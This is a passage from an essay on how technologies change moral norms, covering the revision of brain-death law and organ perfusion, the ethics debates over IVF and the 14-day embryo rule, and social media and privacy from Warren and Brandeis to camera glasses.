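By 2020 American practice no longer matched the wording of the model law. The act requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but some patients who meet the standard tests for brain death still release antidiuretic hormone, which the brain controls to limit water loss. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists this mismatch among the questions the drafters of a new version had to settle. Another was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". In this debate, a function has stopped irreversibly if nothing could restart it, and permanently if it will not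 restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it.

One option in the Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023) would have required only permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brain-stem reflexes. This would have matched the law to what doctors test. According to Angelus News, the US Catholic bishops saw it as replacing whole brain death with "partial brain death". They had accepted the old definition because it required the entire brain to have stopped functioning, so they found a definition that described the tests more accurately less acceptable.

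The commission paused the revision indefinitely in 2023. NYU Langone describes a survey of 41 organizations' views, in which most medical groups supported aligning the law with medical standards. Clinton thinks a successful revision will have to adopt an account of what death is, as Bernat wanted in the 1980s. That would give judges and doctors better guidance in unusual cases, but the disagreements that stopped the revision were largely about what death is.

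### Restarting the circulation

Doctors now declare about half of American deceased donors dead by the older test, a stopped heart. They withdraw life support from a patient who is not brain dead, and after the heart stops, they usually wait five minutes before declaring death. Medscape's *Does New Heart Transplant Method Challenge Definition of Death?* explains that the lack of oxygen during this process may injure the heart, and that surgeons need to see it beating to judge whether it is fit for transplant.

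In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons solve this problem by connecting the body to a pump that restores the flow of warm blood to the organs. They first block the vessels that lead to the head so that the brain gets no blood. Once the pump is running, the heart may start beating again.

The American College of Physicians objected to normothermic regional perfusion in 2021, arguing that if circulation can be restored, its loss was not irreversible. Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024) quotes the College's description of the procedure as organ retrieval after "the induction of brain death". Changing "irreversible" to "permanent" would not fully answer the objection, because someone does restart the circulation. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) defends the procedure, arguing that it begins only after the patient's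 own medical team has determined death independently of the donation process.

The strongest defence is probably that only circulation to the brain matters. On that view, the patient stays dead because the brain never gets blood again, whatever the heart does. This is close to Bernat's claim that all death is brain death, which the model law's drafters declined to adopt. It also makes the patient's status depend on whether the surgeons have blocked the right vessels.

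They have not always succeeded. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, said in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that teams had seen signs of life when blood reached a donor's brain. In May, John Magee, board president of the national transplant network, wrote in HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* that surgeons should cut the vessels as well as block them, so that any leaking blood would drain before reaching the brain. He also told them not to use paralytic drugs, which could hide an attempt to breathe. If a donor showed signs of life, the team was to return the patient immediately to the doctors who had been treating them.

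On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first national policy on the procedure, to take effect on 6 December. The policy requires surgeons to block and open the vessels. Morgan doubts this adds much protection, since most surgeons already did both. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, objects to the procedure even when it works as intended, because she thinks the donors "are no longer dead" once their blood is moving. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency in charge, replies that the procedure is safe if surgeons do it properly and that it will provide more and better organs.

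The cardiologist Sandeep Jauhar and two colleagues proposed a different solution in the *New York Times* in July 2025. They wanted the law to count irreversibly comatose patients on life support as dead, so that restarting the heart would not affect whether the donor was dead. They argued that a person ceases to exist when the capacity for consciousness is permanently lost, which is essentially what Veatch had argued fifty years earlier. Under this definition, surgeons could use the pump without breaking the dead donor rule, but only because the law would count as dead some patients who are now legally alive.

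## In vitro fertilization and making embryos outside the body

In vitro fertilization (IVF) divided people over how a human life may begin. They had longer to think about it beforehand than they had with brain death, which divided them over when a life ends. In IVF, a doctor takes eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilizes them in a dish and places an embryo in her uterus a few days later. The Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilizing human eggs this way in 1969, nine years before the first IVF birth. Theologians, philosophers and scientists spent much of that time arguing about whether he should continue.

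### An experiment on the child

Leon Kass, a doctor and biochemist who also criticized the Kansas brain-death law, published his main objection to IVF in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 1971, in an article that the U.S. Congress later reprinted. He argued that parents may accept a risky treatment for a sick child because it might help that child, but IVF can't be a treatment for a child who doesn't exist yet. Researchers had transferred embryos in mice and rabbits and seen no gross deformities, but they had not looked systematically for subtler defects, and nobody had managed it in monkeys. Even healthy monkeys born this way, Kass argued, would not rule out intellectual disability in humans. He concluded that nobody may choose to create a child and also choose unknown hazards for that child.

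But a child harmed by IVF would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers later named this the non-identity problem. Kass compared IVF to giving a pregnant woman thalidomide, but without the drug she would have had the same child, uninjured. His other example, conceiving a child with deliberately irradiated sperm, is closer to IVF. That does seem wrong, but perhaps only because the couple could have used healthy sperm. A woman with blocked fallopian tubes often had no safer way to have a child of her own. Kass might have answered that she could adopt, as he advised couples to do when both partners carried a severe genetic disease.

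He also denied that infertility was a disease. Repairing a woman's fallopian tubes would treat her, whereas IVF satisfied her desire for a child but left her as infertile as before. He didn't object to that desire, but he thought that treating infertility as one person's medical problem would weaken the bond between having children and marriage. He also argued that once doctors began using laboratory fertilization for infertile couples, they could use it for any purpose, including cloning and growing a fetus outside the body. He asked for a moratorium at least until researchers had established that the procedure was safe, and suggested that the public might have to make the final decision.

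Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, opposed all IVF. He attacked it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1972 and again in *On In Vitro Fertilization*, his testimony to a federal ethics board. He thought the possibility of producing a damaged human being was "irremovable", so no animal studies could have satisfied him. He also predicted "wombs-for-hire", attempts to design descendants, and eventually laboratory reproduction from start to finish.

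### Edwards's replies

Edwards answered that medicine often treats a condition without curing it. Spectacles don't cure short sight and insulin doesn't cure diabetes, but doctors prescribe both. This seems a good reply to Kass's point about desire, though not to his point about risk, since people who wear spectacles take any risk themselves. On risk, Edwards relied on the animal results and the tendency of badly damaged embryos to die early. Kass had already objected that nobody could count on all of them being miscarried.

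They also disagreed about the embryo. In a survey for the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), the ethicist LeRoy Walters lists four arguments that Edwards gave against treating early embryos as people:

1. Fertilization is not a clear beginning, because essential steps in development come before ovulation and an egg can start to develop without sperm.
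2. Experiments that move a cell's nucleus into an egg suggest that any nucleus could potentially sustain an embryo.
3. Many people accept intrauterine devices, which he thought almost certainly expelled early embryos.
4. Many people accept abortion for inherited disorders but not infanticide, so they must think that rights develop gradually.

The last two arguments have force only against people who accept those practices. The second argument is more general. It holds that if the potential to become a person were enough to give something rights, an ordinary skin cell might have them. An opponent can answer that a skin cell needs someone to turn it into an embryo first, whereas an embryo needs only a suitable place to grow.

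Andre Hellegers and Richard McCormick pointed out that about 200 transferred embryos had died in Edwards's work before one survived to birth. They thought people unsure about an embryo's status should give it the benefit of the doubt. Another theologian, George Lobo, was less troubled, because about half of all embryos die naturally in the first two weeks.

The objections limited public funding for IVF research. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards in 1971, partly on ethical grounds. Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* reports that a 1975 order barred American federal funding of IVF experiments unless a national ethics board approved them, and that the government did not form the board until January 1978. Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe continued with private money. On 25 July 1978, Lesley Brown gave birth to a healthy girl, Louise, in Oldham.

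The first IVF monkey was not born until 1983, so Edwards and Steptoe had skipped the test that Kass considered the minimum. Louise Brown's health showed that IVF could produce a healthy child, but not that they had been right to take a risk they knew so little about.

### What the public thought

In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was against God's will. In August 1978, 60% favoured IVF and 53% said they would try it if they could not have a child, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*.

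The polls were nine years apart and asked different questions, so we can't tell from them when opinion moved or by how much, or whether one healthy baby changed people's minds within weeks. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that people first reacted to the birth with joy and hope, and that others have since rewritten this history in response to public opposition to cloning and designer babies. The scholars who wrote about IVF in the 1970s may have been more hostile to it than most people were.

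*Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that in Australian polls, support for using IVF to help infertile married couples was already 77% in 1981, the year Australia had a series of IVF births, and reached 86% in 2001.

### How the predictions turned out

Walters found that the ethical literature raised harm to the child most often, ahead of the status of the embryo and the long-term effects on society. Harm to the child was also the critics' least accurate prediction, at least if they expected gross deformities. More than 10 million people have now been born through IVF, and most are healthy.

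IVF carries some risks. In 2012 Michael Davies and colleagues reported major birth defects in 8.3% of South Australian births after assisted conception and 5.8% of other births. For standard IVF, the difference was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for the parents' age, health and other characteristics. The difference remained significant for a later technique in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg. IVF babies are also somewhat more likely to be born early or small. Clinics caused much of the early harm by transferring several embryos at once, which raised the chance of pregnancy but produced many twins and triplets.

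Ramsey and Kass were more accurate about how people would use the technology. Louise Brown came from a single egg collected in a natural cycle. Clinics soon began using drugs to obtain many eggs at once, and by the mid-1980s they could freeze the spare embryos. A survey in the early 2000s found about 400,000 frozen embryos in American clinics. Walters had suggested avoiding spare embryos by fertilizing one egg at a time and freezing the rest unfertilized, but egg freezing worked poorly for decades.

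Surrogates began carrying other women's genetic children in the mid-1980s, often for pay. In 1990, doctors reported the first pregnancies from genetically tested embryos. Ramsey's last prediction, gestation entirely outside the body, has not come true.

Kass's fear about marriage is harder to assess. Single women and same-sex couples now have children through IVF, often with donated eggs or sperm, so the technology has loosened the tie between childbearing and marriage. Kass saw this as a reason for caution, but many of those parents think it is one of the best things about IVF. Studies have generally found that their children do well, but this can't settle the matter for someone who thinks children should come from a married couple's union regardless of how well they would do otherwise.

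Kass's view changed in two directions. In an essay in *The Public Interest*, Kass (1979) recalled concluding in 1972 that it would be foolish to acquire and use these powers. By 1979 he was more willing to accept IVF for a married couple who used their own egg and sperm, and he worried more about donors, surrogates and research. But he had also become more protective of the embryo. Walters notes that Kass admitted in 1971 that he was unsure of its status. Kass later argued that it might deserve protection because it is alive, develops continuously into a fetus, and exists only because somebody deliberately made it. In 2004 the presidential council he chaired called for studies of the health of IVF children rather than a ban on IVF. It also asked Congress to prohibit research on embryos beyond a limit of 10 to 14 days.

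### Why fourteen days

Britain already had a similar limit. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into IVF and embryo research. Her 16-member committee could not agree on what people owed to an embryo. Three members opposed all embryo research, and four more opposed creating embryos for it.

The Warnock report of 1984 addressed how people should treat embryos, rather than when a person begins to exist. It gave embryos a "special status" short of a person's and recommended that scientists never grow one for more than 14 days. The biological reason for the limit was the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at around that time and marks the future axis of the body. Until then, an embryo has no nervous system and can still split into twins, so it isn't settled how many individuals it will become. Opponents answered that being able to split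 doesn't prevent an embryo from already being one individual, just as a flatworm that can be cut into two living worms is one worm beforehand.

Warnock preferred a fixed number of days to a stage of development because inspectors could check it. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". The American ethics board had chosen the same number in 1979 for a different reason, that an embryo has normally finished implanting by then.

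Parliament made the 14-day limit law in 1990. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains that researchers must stop when the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first. The limit offers little to someone who thinks an embryo is a person, because the embryo still dies. But opponents of embryo research gained a criminal law and a regulator, and scientists gained permission to do the research.

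In the mid-1980s, some scientists began calling an embryo in its first two weeks a "pre-embryo". Critics thought the scientists had invented the term to win the vote. This is a clear example of conceptual mediation, because accepting the word meant conceding much of the argument.

### Pressure to move the limit

For 25 years the 14-day rule placed almost no limit on scientists' work, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes a collection of views on legal limit* describes how their results prompted a workshop on whether to change the rule. Researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, according to a 2026 briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

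In 2024 the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, recommended extending the limit on human embryo research to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Scientists hope to learn about miscarriage and congenital disorders by studying embryos in their third and fourth weeks. After about 28 days, they can study tissue from terminated pregnancies instead. The Progress Educational Trust, which supports the change, cites two polls and a public dialogue between 2017 and 2023 as evidence that the public is open to it.

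The developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told BBC Science Focus that most scientists in the field want the fourteen-day limit extended. Some of those who don't are afraid of provoking tighter restrictions. The 2025 commentary *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* credits the rule's clarity and stability with earning public trust.

Whether scientists would be breaking a bargain by going past 14 days depends on why the committee chose that limit. If it did so because of the primitive streak, better culture techniques are irrelevant, since the streak still appears at the same time. If the committee was weighing the embryo's status against the value of research, a longer limit could be consistent with its reasoning, because research after day 14 is now possible and may be useful. But the same kind of argument could later be made for extending a 28-day limit.

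In early December 2026 the British limit was still 14 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was asking people to consider three possible futures for it in its *Public dialogue*. Scientists can also use stem cells to build structures that resemble embryos, and current British rules don't cover these structures. The council wants Parliament to regulate them separately, and warns that treating them as embryos has effectively halted such research in Australia.

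The Netherlands reopened the question that had split Warnock's committee, whether scientists may create embryos for research. On 10 November 2026 its Senate voted 38 to 35 to allow this, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Supporters argued that embryos left over from IVF are already too developed to show what happens just after fertilization. The law keeps the 14-day limit and forbids implanting the embryos. Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d’embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026) reports that Senator Ilse Bezaan called the proposal morally reprehensible and said there were good alternatives.

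### Approving of IVF but not of what happens to embryos

The Catholic Church still rejects IVF, on the same principle it uses to reject contraception. Its 1987 instruction *Donum Vitae* applies that principle even when a married couple use their own egg and sperm and no embryo dies. When embryos do die, the Church also objects because it holds that an embryo is owed the respect due to a person from conception.

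In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court applied the second idea to a civil claim. A hospital patient had wandered into a storage area and dropped several couples' frozen embryos. The court ruled that the embryos were children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor, so their parents could sue. Several clinics stopped treatment for fear of being sued. Within three weeks the legislature gave them immunity, but it did not say whether an embryo was a child. In June the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, urged its members to use only reproductive technologies that respect every embryo's right to life, but it did not condemn all IVF.

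A Gallup poll in May 2024 found a similar split among Americans generally. SPUC's *IVF acceptable only because public isn’t aware of human price tag* reports that 82% called IVF morally acceptable, while 43% said it was wrong to destroy embryos created through it. These figures add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of respondents held both views. In *Gallup poll shows Americans are confused about IVF*, Sielicki infers that a third of the public doesn't understand what IVF involves. Both articles come from groups that campaign against abortion. Ignorance is only one possible explanation, since someone could consistently approve of IVF while wanting clinics to make fewer embryos or couples to donate the spare ones.

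### Ranking embryos by their genes

Clinics have long tested embryos for disorders caused by a single gene. They can now also estimate traits that thousands of genes influence, such as an embryo's risk of diabetes or its future height or intelligence. The estimate, called a polygenic score, adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began offering parents predictions of intelligence.

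The likely benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose a score explains a share *R*² of the variation in a trait whose standard deviation is *σ*. Only about half of the genetic variation lies between siblings, so parents who pick the highest-scoring embryo can expect a gain over the average embryo of

*m* × *σ* × √(*R*²/2),

where *m* depends on how many embryos they have and is about 1.16 for five. IQ has a standard deviation of 15. A score that explains 5% of the variation would give a gain of about 2.8 points, and one that explains 15% would give about 4.8. Both figures assume that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers, which scores for intelligence generally don't, and that the chosen embryo leads to a birth. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry.

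The European Society of Human Genetics has called the practice unproven and unethical. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos this way, but *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that some patients were sending their embryos' genetic data to an American company for ranking. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life. If he is right, even a small gain is a reason to choose one embryo over another, provided the gain is real and the test is cheap.

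Selecting an embryo doesn't alter it, so the chosen child can hardly claim to have been harmed. Kass's stronger objection is to the parents' attitude. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Genetic Genie* describes his view that IVF leads to designer babies and turns procreation into "manufacture". Parents who choose an embryo to avoid a fatal childhood disease don't seem to be treating the child as a product. Those who pay to select for three extra IQ points might be, although parents who pay for private tutors want much the same thing. The difference may be that a tutor helps a child the parents already have, while ranking embryos determines which child they will have.

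Many Americans don't seem to find that difference decisive. In a survey that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in 2023, 38% said they would probably use such screening to raise a child's chance of attending a top college by two percentage points, if they were already having IVF and the service was free and safe.

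## Social media and norms of privacy

The norm of privacy that social media has challenged is itself partly a product of technology. In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a camera that an amateur could carry around and use without training. In *The Right to Privacy*, the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis (1890) complained that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded private and domestic life. They argued that American courts should recognize a right "to be let alone", a phrase they took from the judge Thomas Cooley.

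### A right for the age of the camera

Contract law protected people reasonably well when they had to sit for a portrait. In 1888 an English court stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling a customer's portrait because she had hired him only to make copies for her. During the argument, the judge asked what would happen if someone took such a picture secretly, and her lawyer answered that there would be no contract. Portable cameras made that situation common because they let strangers take pictures without any agreement.

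Warren and Brandeis looked for a broader principle in older cases about letters and art. In 1849 an English court had stopped a publisher from selling copies of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, and even from printing a description of them. Property rights couldn't easily explain this. If a man writes in his diary that he didn't dine with his wife, for example, he wants to keep the fact private and doesn't care about the entry's literary value. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts had really been protecting "inviolate personality", so the same principle already covered a person's face.

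New York's highest court rejected a right to privacy in 1902, in the case of a girl whose picture a flour company had used in advertisements without asking her. The state legislature outlawed such uses the following year, and Georgia's Supreme Court accepted a right to privacy in 1905.

Warren and Brandeis also thought that printed gossip created its own demand, and that the more of it people read, the lower their moral standards would sink.

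Two of the limits Warren and Brandeis put on the right to privacy matter for social media. The right didn't cover matters of legitimate public interest, and it ended once a person published the facts or agreed to their publication. Telling a restricted group didn't count as publishing. They admitted that the right's exact limits would be difficult to set "in advance of experience".

### Information in its setting

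It is hard to say whether someone who posts a photograph for 400 Facebook friends has published it or shared it with a restricted group. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum ties privacy to the norms of particular settings, so sharing the same information can be appropriate in one setting and a violation in another. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

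*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), a later statement of Nissenbaum's theory, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Nissenbaum argues that cameras in public places change these terms, because someone in the street can look back at a passer-by but can't see who is watching through a camera. She is answering defenders of such cameras, who often say that nothing has changed because any passer-by could already see the person being filmed.

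Nissenbaum's theory explains why people can want privacy for things they have already told somebody. But a new technology often creates a setting without established norms, so people must borrow norms from an older one. Nissenbaum, for example, compared search engines to public libraries. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that a company with good lawyers can usually find a comparison that suits it. Nissenbaum's second test is whether a new practice serves the setting's purposes and broader moral values better than the old one did. Diamantis replies that companies can argue over purposes just as skilfully. This seems right as a warning about courts, but a theory can be correct even if lawyers can easily exploit it.

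### Two episodes at Facebook

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and had a billion users by late 2012. It reached that number in less time than IVF researchers took to go from the first fertilized human eggs to the first birth.

On 5 September 2006, Facebook introduced the News Feed, which listed friends' recent activity on each user's home page. Until then, users had to visit a friend's profile to learn, for example, that the friend's relationship had ended. Facebook had fewer than ten million users, and within days about 700,000 of them had joined a group protesting against the change. The company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, first told them to calm down, then apologized and added some privacy controls, but kept the News Feed.

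Facebook was now announcing news that friends previously had to look for. Zuckerberg pointed out that nobody could see anything they couldn't have seen before, which would answer the protesters if privacy meant only secrecy. On Nissenbaum's account, the change in how friends got the news gave the protesters a real complaint.

Facebook's growth after the launch of News Feed is weak evidence that the protesters changed their minds, although people often say that users objected and then got used to it. Three weeks after the launch, the site opened to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address, and many later users had never known it without a News Feed.

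In the second episode, an interview on 8 January 2010, Zuckerberg said that people had become comfortable sharing more information, more openly and with more people, and that this social norm was "just something that has evolved over time". Journalists shortened this to the claim that privacy was no longer a social norm, which is stronger and harder to check than what he said. Fortune's *Should Google know your deepest darkest secrets* (2014) repeated the shorter version four years later.

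### What 5,076 users showed to strangers

In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network, most of them undergraduates at the start. They took seven snapshots of the profiles between November 2005 and May 2011, each time using an account with no friends so that they saw only what a stranger in the same university network could see. They recorded whether each person displayed twelve items, including a birthdate, a phone number and favourite films.

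Between 2005 and October 2009, three months before Zuckerberg's interview, the share of users displaying each of the twelve items fell, usually by a lot. Some of these shares then rose again. For six of the items, the table gives the percentage of the panel who showed each one to strangers.

| Item | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Facebook made it a public link in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hometown | 79 | 14 | 33 | 41 | Yes |
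| High school | 86 | 22 | 39 | 41 | Yes |
| Favourite music | 67 | 14 | 37 | 36 | Yes |
| Birthdate | 86 | 22 | 15 | 13 | No |
| Political views | 60 | 14 | 8 | 6 | No |
| Instant messenger name | 74 | 14 | 14 | 2 | No |

The rise is weak support for Zuckerberg because it occurred in items affected by Facebook's own changes. In December 2009 Facebook introduced new privacy settings, and in April 2010 it began turning hometowns, schools and favourites into links to public pages. The screen that asked users to switch had buttons to link everything or decide later. An option in smaller type let them choose pages one at a time, but there was no button for refusing. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the December settings had overridden users' existing choices without adequately telling them.

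Stutzman and his co-authors concluded that Facebook's changes, rather than a taste for openness, had caused the rise. The last column of the table is good evidence for this, since it is hard to see why people who had grown more open would share exactly the things Facebook had converted. The public links are a weaker explanation for the slight rise in people showing a home address in 2010, but that figure fell back the next year.

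Zuckerberg was partly right, since people were sharing more with their friends. A 2012 profile had over three times as many fields as a 2005 one, and Facebook said in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. The researchers couldn't check this because their account had no friends. Users also shared all of this information with Facebook, and often with the makers of apps, whom the study calls "silent listeners". In 2018 it came out that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million people. Only a few hundred thousand of them had installed the app that collected the data, and the rest were friends of people who had.

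The panel is limited as evidence about values. Its members were all students at one selective university, and they got older. A 20-year-old in 2005 was 26 by the end and probably had an employer. Parents and bosses had joined Facebook by then, so someone whose values never changed would still have had good reason to hide more. The data also don't show whether people deleted an item or hid it. However, Dey, Jelveh and Ross found the same trend in a much larger study of about 1.4 million New York users, where the share who hid their list of friends rose from 17% to 53% between March 2010 and June 2011.

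More recent surveys suggest that people still care about privacy. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of Americans said they were concerned about how companies used their data, compared with 79% in 2019. But 56% said they frequently agreed to privacy policies without reading them.

### Why people share what they say they want to protect

Researchers call this mismatch between stated concern and conduct the privacy paradox. One explanation is that values have changed but people still express concern because it is the respectable answer. Danaher and Sætra recall that the legal scholar Alan Westin already worried in the 1960s that technology would make surveillance normal. Van de Poel and Kudina give the simpler example of glass office doors, which lead people to expect openness at work and to behave as if someone were watching.

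An experiment at MIT seems to support this explanation. The economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered students pizza in return for their friends' email addresses. Students who had said they cared about privacy gave up the addresses about as readily as the others. But an email address isn't very private, and the students were giving up their friends' privacy rather than their own.

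Another explanation is that people still value privacy but find it too much work to protect. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would need about 200 hours to read the privacy policy of every website they visited in a year. Shorter policies might not help much. Nissenbaum argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that asking for consent assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree, and that they can't.

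Leaving a site altogether is also hard if one's friends stay. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59 if everyone else kept using it. But they were willing to pay about $28 to have all the students at their university, including themselves, give it up. Many of them apparently used TikTok only because the others did. The same trap would keep someone on a site whose data collection they disliked, though the study wasn't about privacy specifically.

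If people accept tracking because it is hard to refuse, they should refuse when it is easy. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, which took one tap. Facebook's parent company expected the change to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

The remaining explanation is that people want privacy from some audiences and not others. Ellison, Vitak and colleagues (2009) describe how social network sites hide the true audience for a post and bring together groups that a person would normally keep apart, which researchers call context collapse. The researchers danah boyd and Alice Marwick interviewed a teenager who was sad after a breakup but didn't want to alarm her mother, so she posted the cheerful-sounding lyrics of "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Her friends, unlike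 her mother, knew the song comes from a crucifixion scene in a Monty Python film.

She was protecting her privacy from her mother, and a survey that only counted her posts would not have shown this. The Carnegie Mellon panel also fits this explanation, since its members hid things from strangers while telling their friends more. But people are bad at judging who sees their posts. Stutzman and colleagues cite a study in which users guessed their audience was 27% of its real size. They also cite experiments in which giving people more control over who saw their information led them to disclose more sensitive things. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the panel study, Alessandro Acquisti, who co-wrote it, said people try to take control of their information while "the network keeps changing".

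These explanations can all be true of the same person. The evidence so far suggests that effort and audience explain more of the mismatch than a general loss of interest in privacy does, mainly because many people refused tracking when Apple made it easy. Some values do seem to have changed, but they concern publicity more than secrecy.

### When to tell and when to keep quiet

In October 2017 women began posting about sexual harassment and assault under the phrase "Me too". Facebook said that 4.7 million people joined the conversation within a day. Warren and Brandeis had listed newspaper reports of sexual relations among the worst abuses of the press, but feminists such as Catharine MacKinnon had long argued that this kind of reticence about sex protected violent men by hiding what they did at home. Many people who followed the posts came to see speaking publicly as brave and the old silence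 as part of the problem. If they are right, some loss of privacy was a moral improvement. It matters, though, that the women mostly chose what to disclose about themselves.

Other people's secrets are, if anything, better protected than before. Most people now think it is seriously wrong to pass on a naked photograph that a partner shared only with them. Every American state has restricted this in some form, and in May 2025 a federal law, the Take It Down Act, made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. Nissenbaum's theory describes the wrong well, because passing on the picture changes both who receives it and the terms on which it is shared.

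Parents who post about their children are a harder case. In 2010 the security company AVG surveyed mothers and found that 92% of American children under two had some presence online. A baby can't consent to the pictures and may dislike them at fifteen. But a parent's own life includes the child, and a lonely mother of a sick baby may find help by writing about the illness online. Parents showed relatives embarrassing photographs long before social media, but the relatives couldn't search them or easily copy them to strangers. A French law of February 2024 makes protecting a child's image part of both parents' responsibility and lets a judge forbid a parent from posting pictures without the other's agreement.

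### Google Glass

In 2013 Google began selling Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, to selected testers for $1,500. It opened sales to the American public in April 2014. Fortune complained that people in front of the camera had no legal way to opt out. *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* (2020) mentions several reports of people attacking wearers in public. It also says that, according to the research firm Toluna, 72% of the public "hated" Glass because of privacy concerns. News reports at the time gave a milder version, that 72% wouldn't wear Glass for that reason.

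In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass to see what people meant by privacy as they encountered the device. They found people expressing new meanings of privacy, a process they called "morality in the making". They offered such studies as a modest response to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects.

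People rarely had to spell out their expectations of privacy before wearable cameras, so it makes sense that Glass would force them to be more specific. Someone who had never thought about privacy in a café might now want to know whether the person opposite was recording, and whether a company would store the video.

That also makes the evidence ambiguous, because a person who first says in 2013 that strangers shouldn't film them over lunch may have a new value, or may always have had it without needing to say so. People who comment online about a gadget are also an unusual group, and most of these commenters had never worn it. The study is stronger evidence that people can work out what they think while a device is still new than that their values changed.

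Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015. The hostility probably contributed, but Glass was also expensive and didn't do much that a phone couldn't.

### Taking things back

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed a notice about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to pay his debts. More than ten years later he had settled the matter, but a search for his name still brought up the notice. In May 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that Google had to consider removing such links when the information was no longer relevant, though the newspaper could keep its page. Since May 2018 the EU's general data protection law has included a right to erasure, which lets people ask organizations to delete their personal data in certain circumstances. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

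*The Right to Privacy* (1890) held that people who published something gave up the right to keep it private. European law now lets people withdraw much of what they have posted, especially what they posted as children. Newspapers in 1890 were also permanent, but hardly anyone would look through old copies to learn about a job applicant. Search engines made forgetting much less likely, and people came to see it as worth protecting by law.

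Governments have also begun to keep children off social media. On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The Australian regulator reported that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. By early 2026, governments in Denmark, Malaysia, France and Spain had announced or begun legislating age limits of 15 or 16.

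The main argument for these laws concerns children's mental health, so they aren't simply a return to older norms of privacy. They may even reduce privacy, because a platform can't exclude 15-year-olds without checking everyone's age, for example by analysing a selfie. The Australian law tries to limit this by forbidding platforms from making government identification the only way to prove one's age. The TikTok experiment gives the best reason for applying a limit to a whole age group. A parent who keeps one child off social media cuts that child off from friends, whereas a law that worked would keep the friends off too. Closing teenagers' accounts doesn't prove that the law works, because they can open new ones or borrow a parent's.

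Camera glasses, by contrast, have become more common. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Facebook's parent company, Meta, reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025. They look like ordinary sunglasses, cost much less than Google Glass and have a small light that comes on during recording. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair to face-search software and identified strangers on the street. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta itself was planning to add facial recognition to the glasses. The same month, the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that contractors in Kenya, who label footage to train Meta's AI, had seen footage of people undressing and having sex.

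The people who buy the new glasses are the ones filming, so the sales don't show that the public has accepted what it rejected in 2014. Passers-by could recognize Glass at once and object to it, but many of the people filmed with the new glasses probably never notice.

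## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

IVF and anesthesia in childbirth both met serious opposition, most of which faded within a generation of the technology working. Human cloning looks like an exception, since nearly nine in ten Americans called it morally wrong in 1997 and nearly as many do now. But nobody has found a safe way to clone a person, so people have never had to judge cloning that works.

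### The response to Dolly

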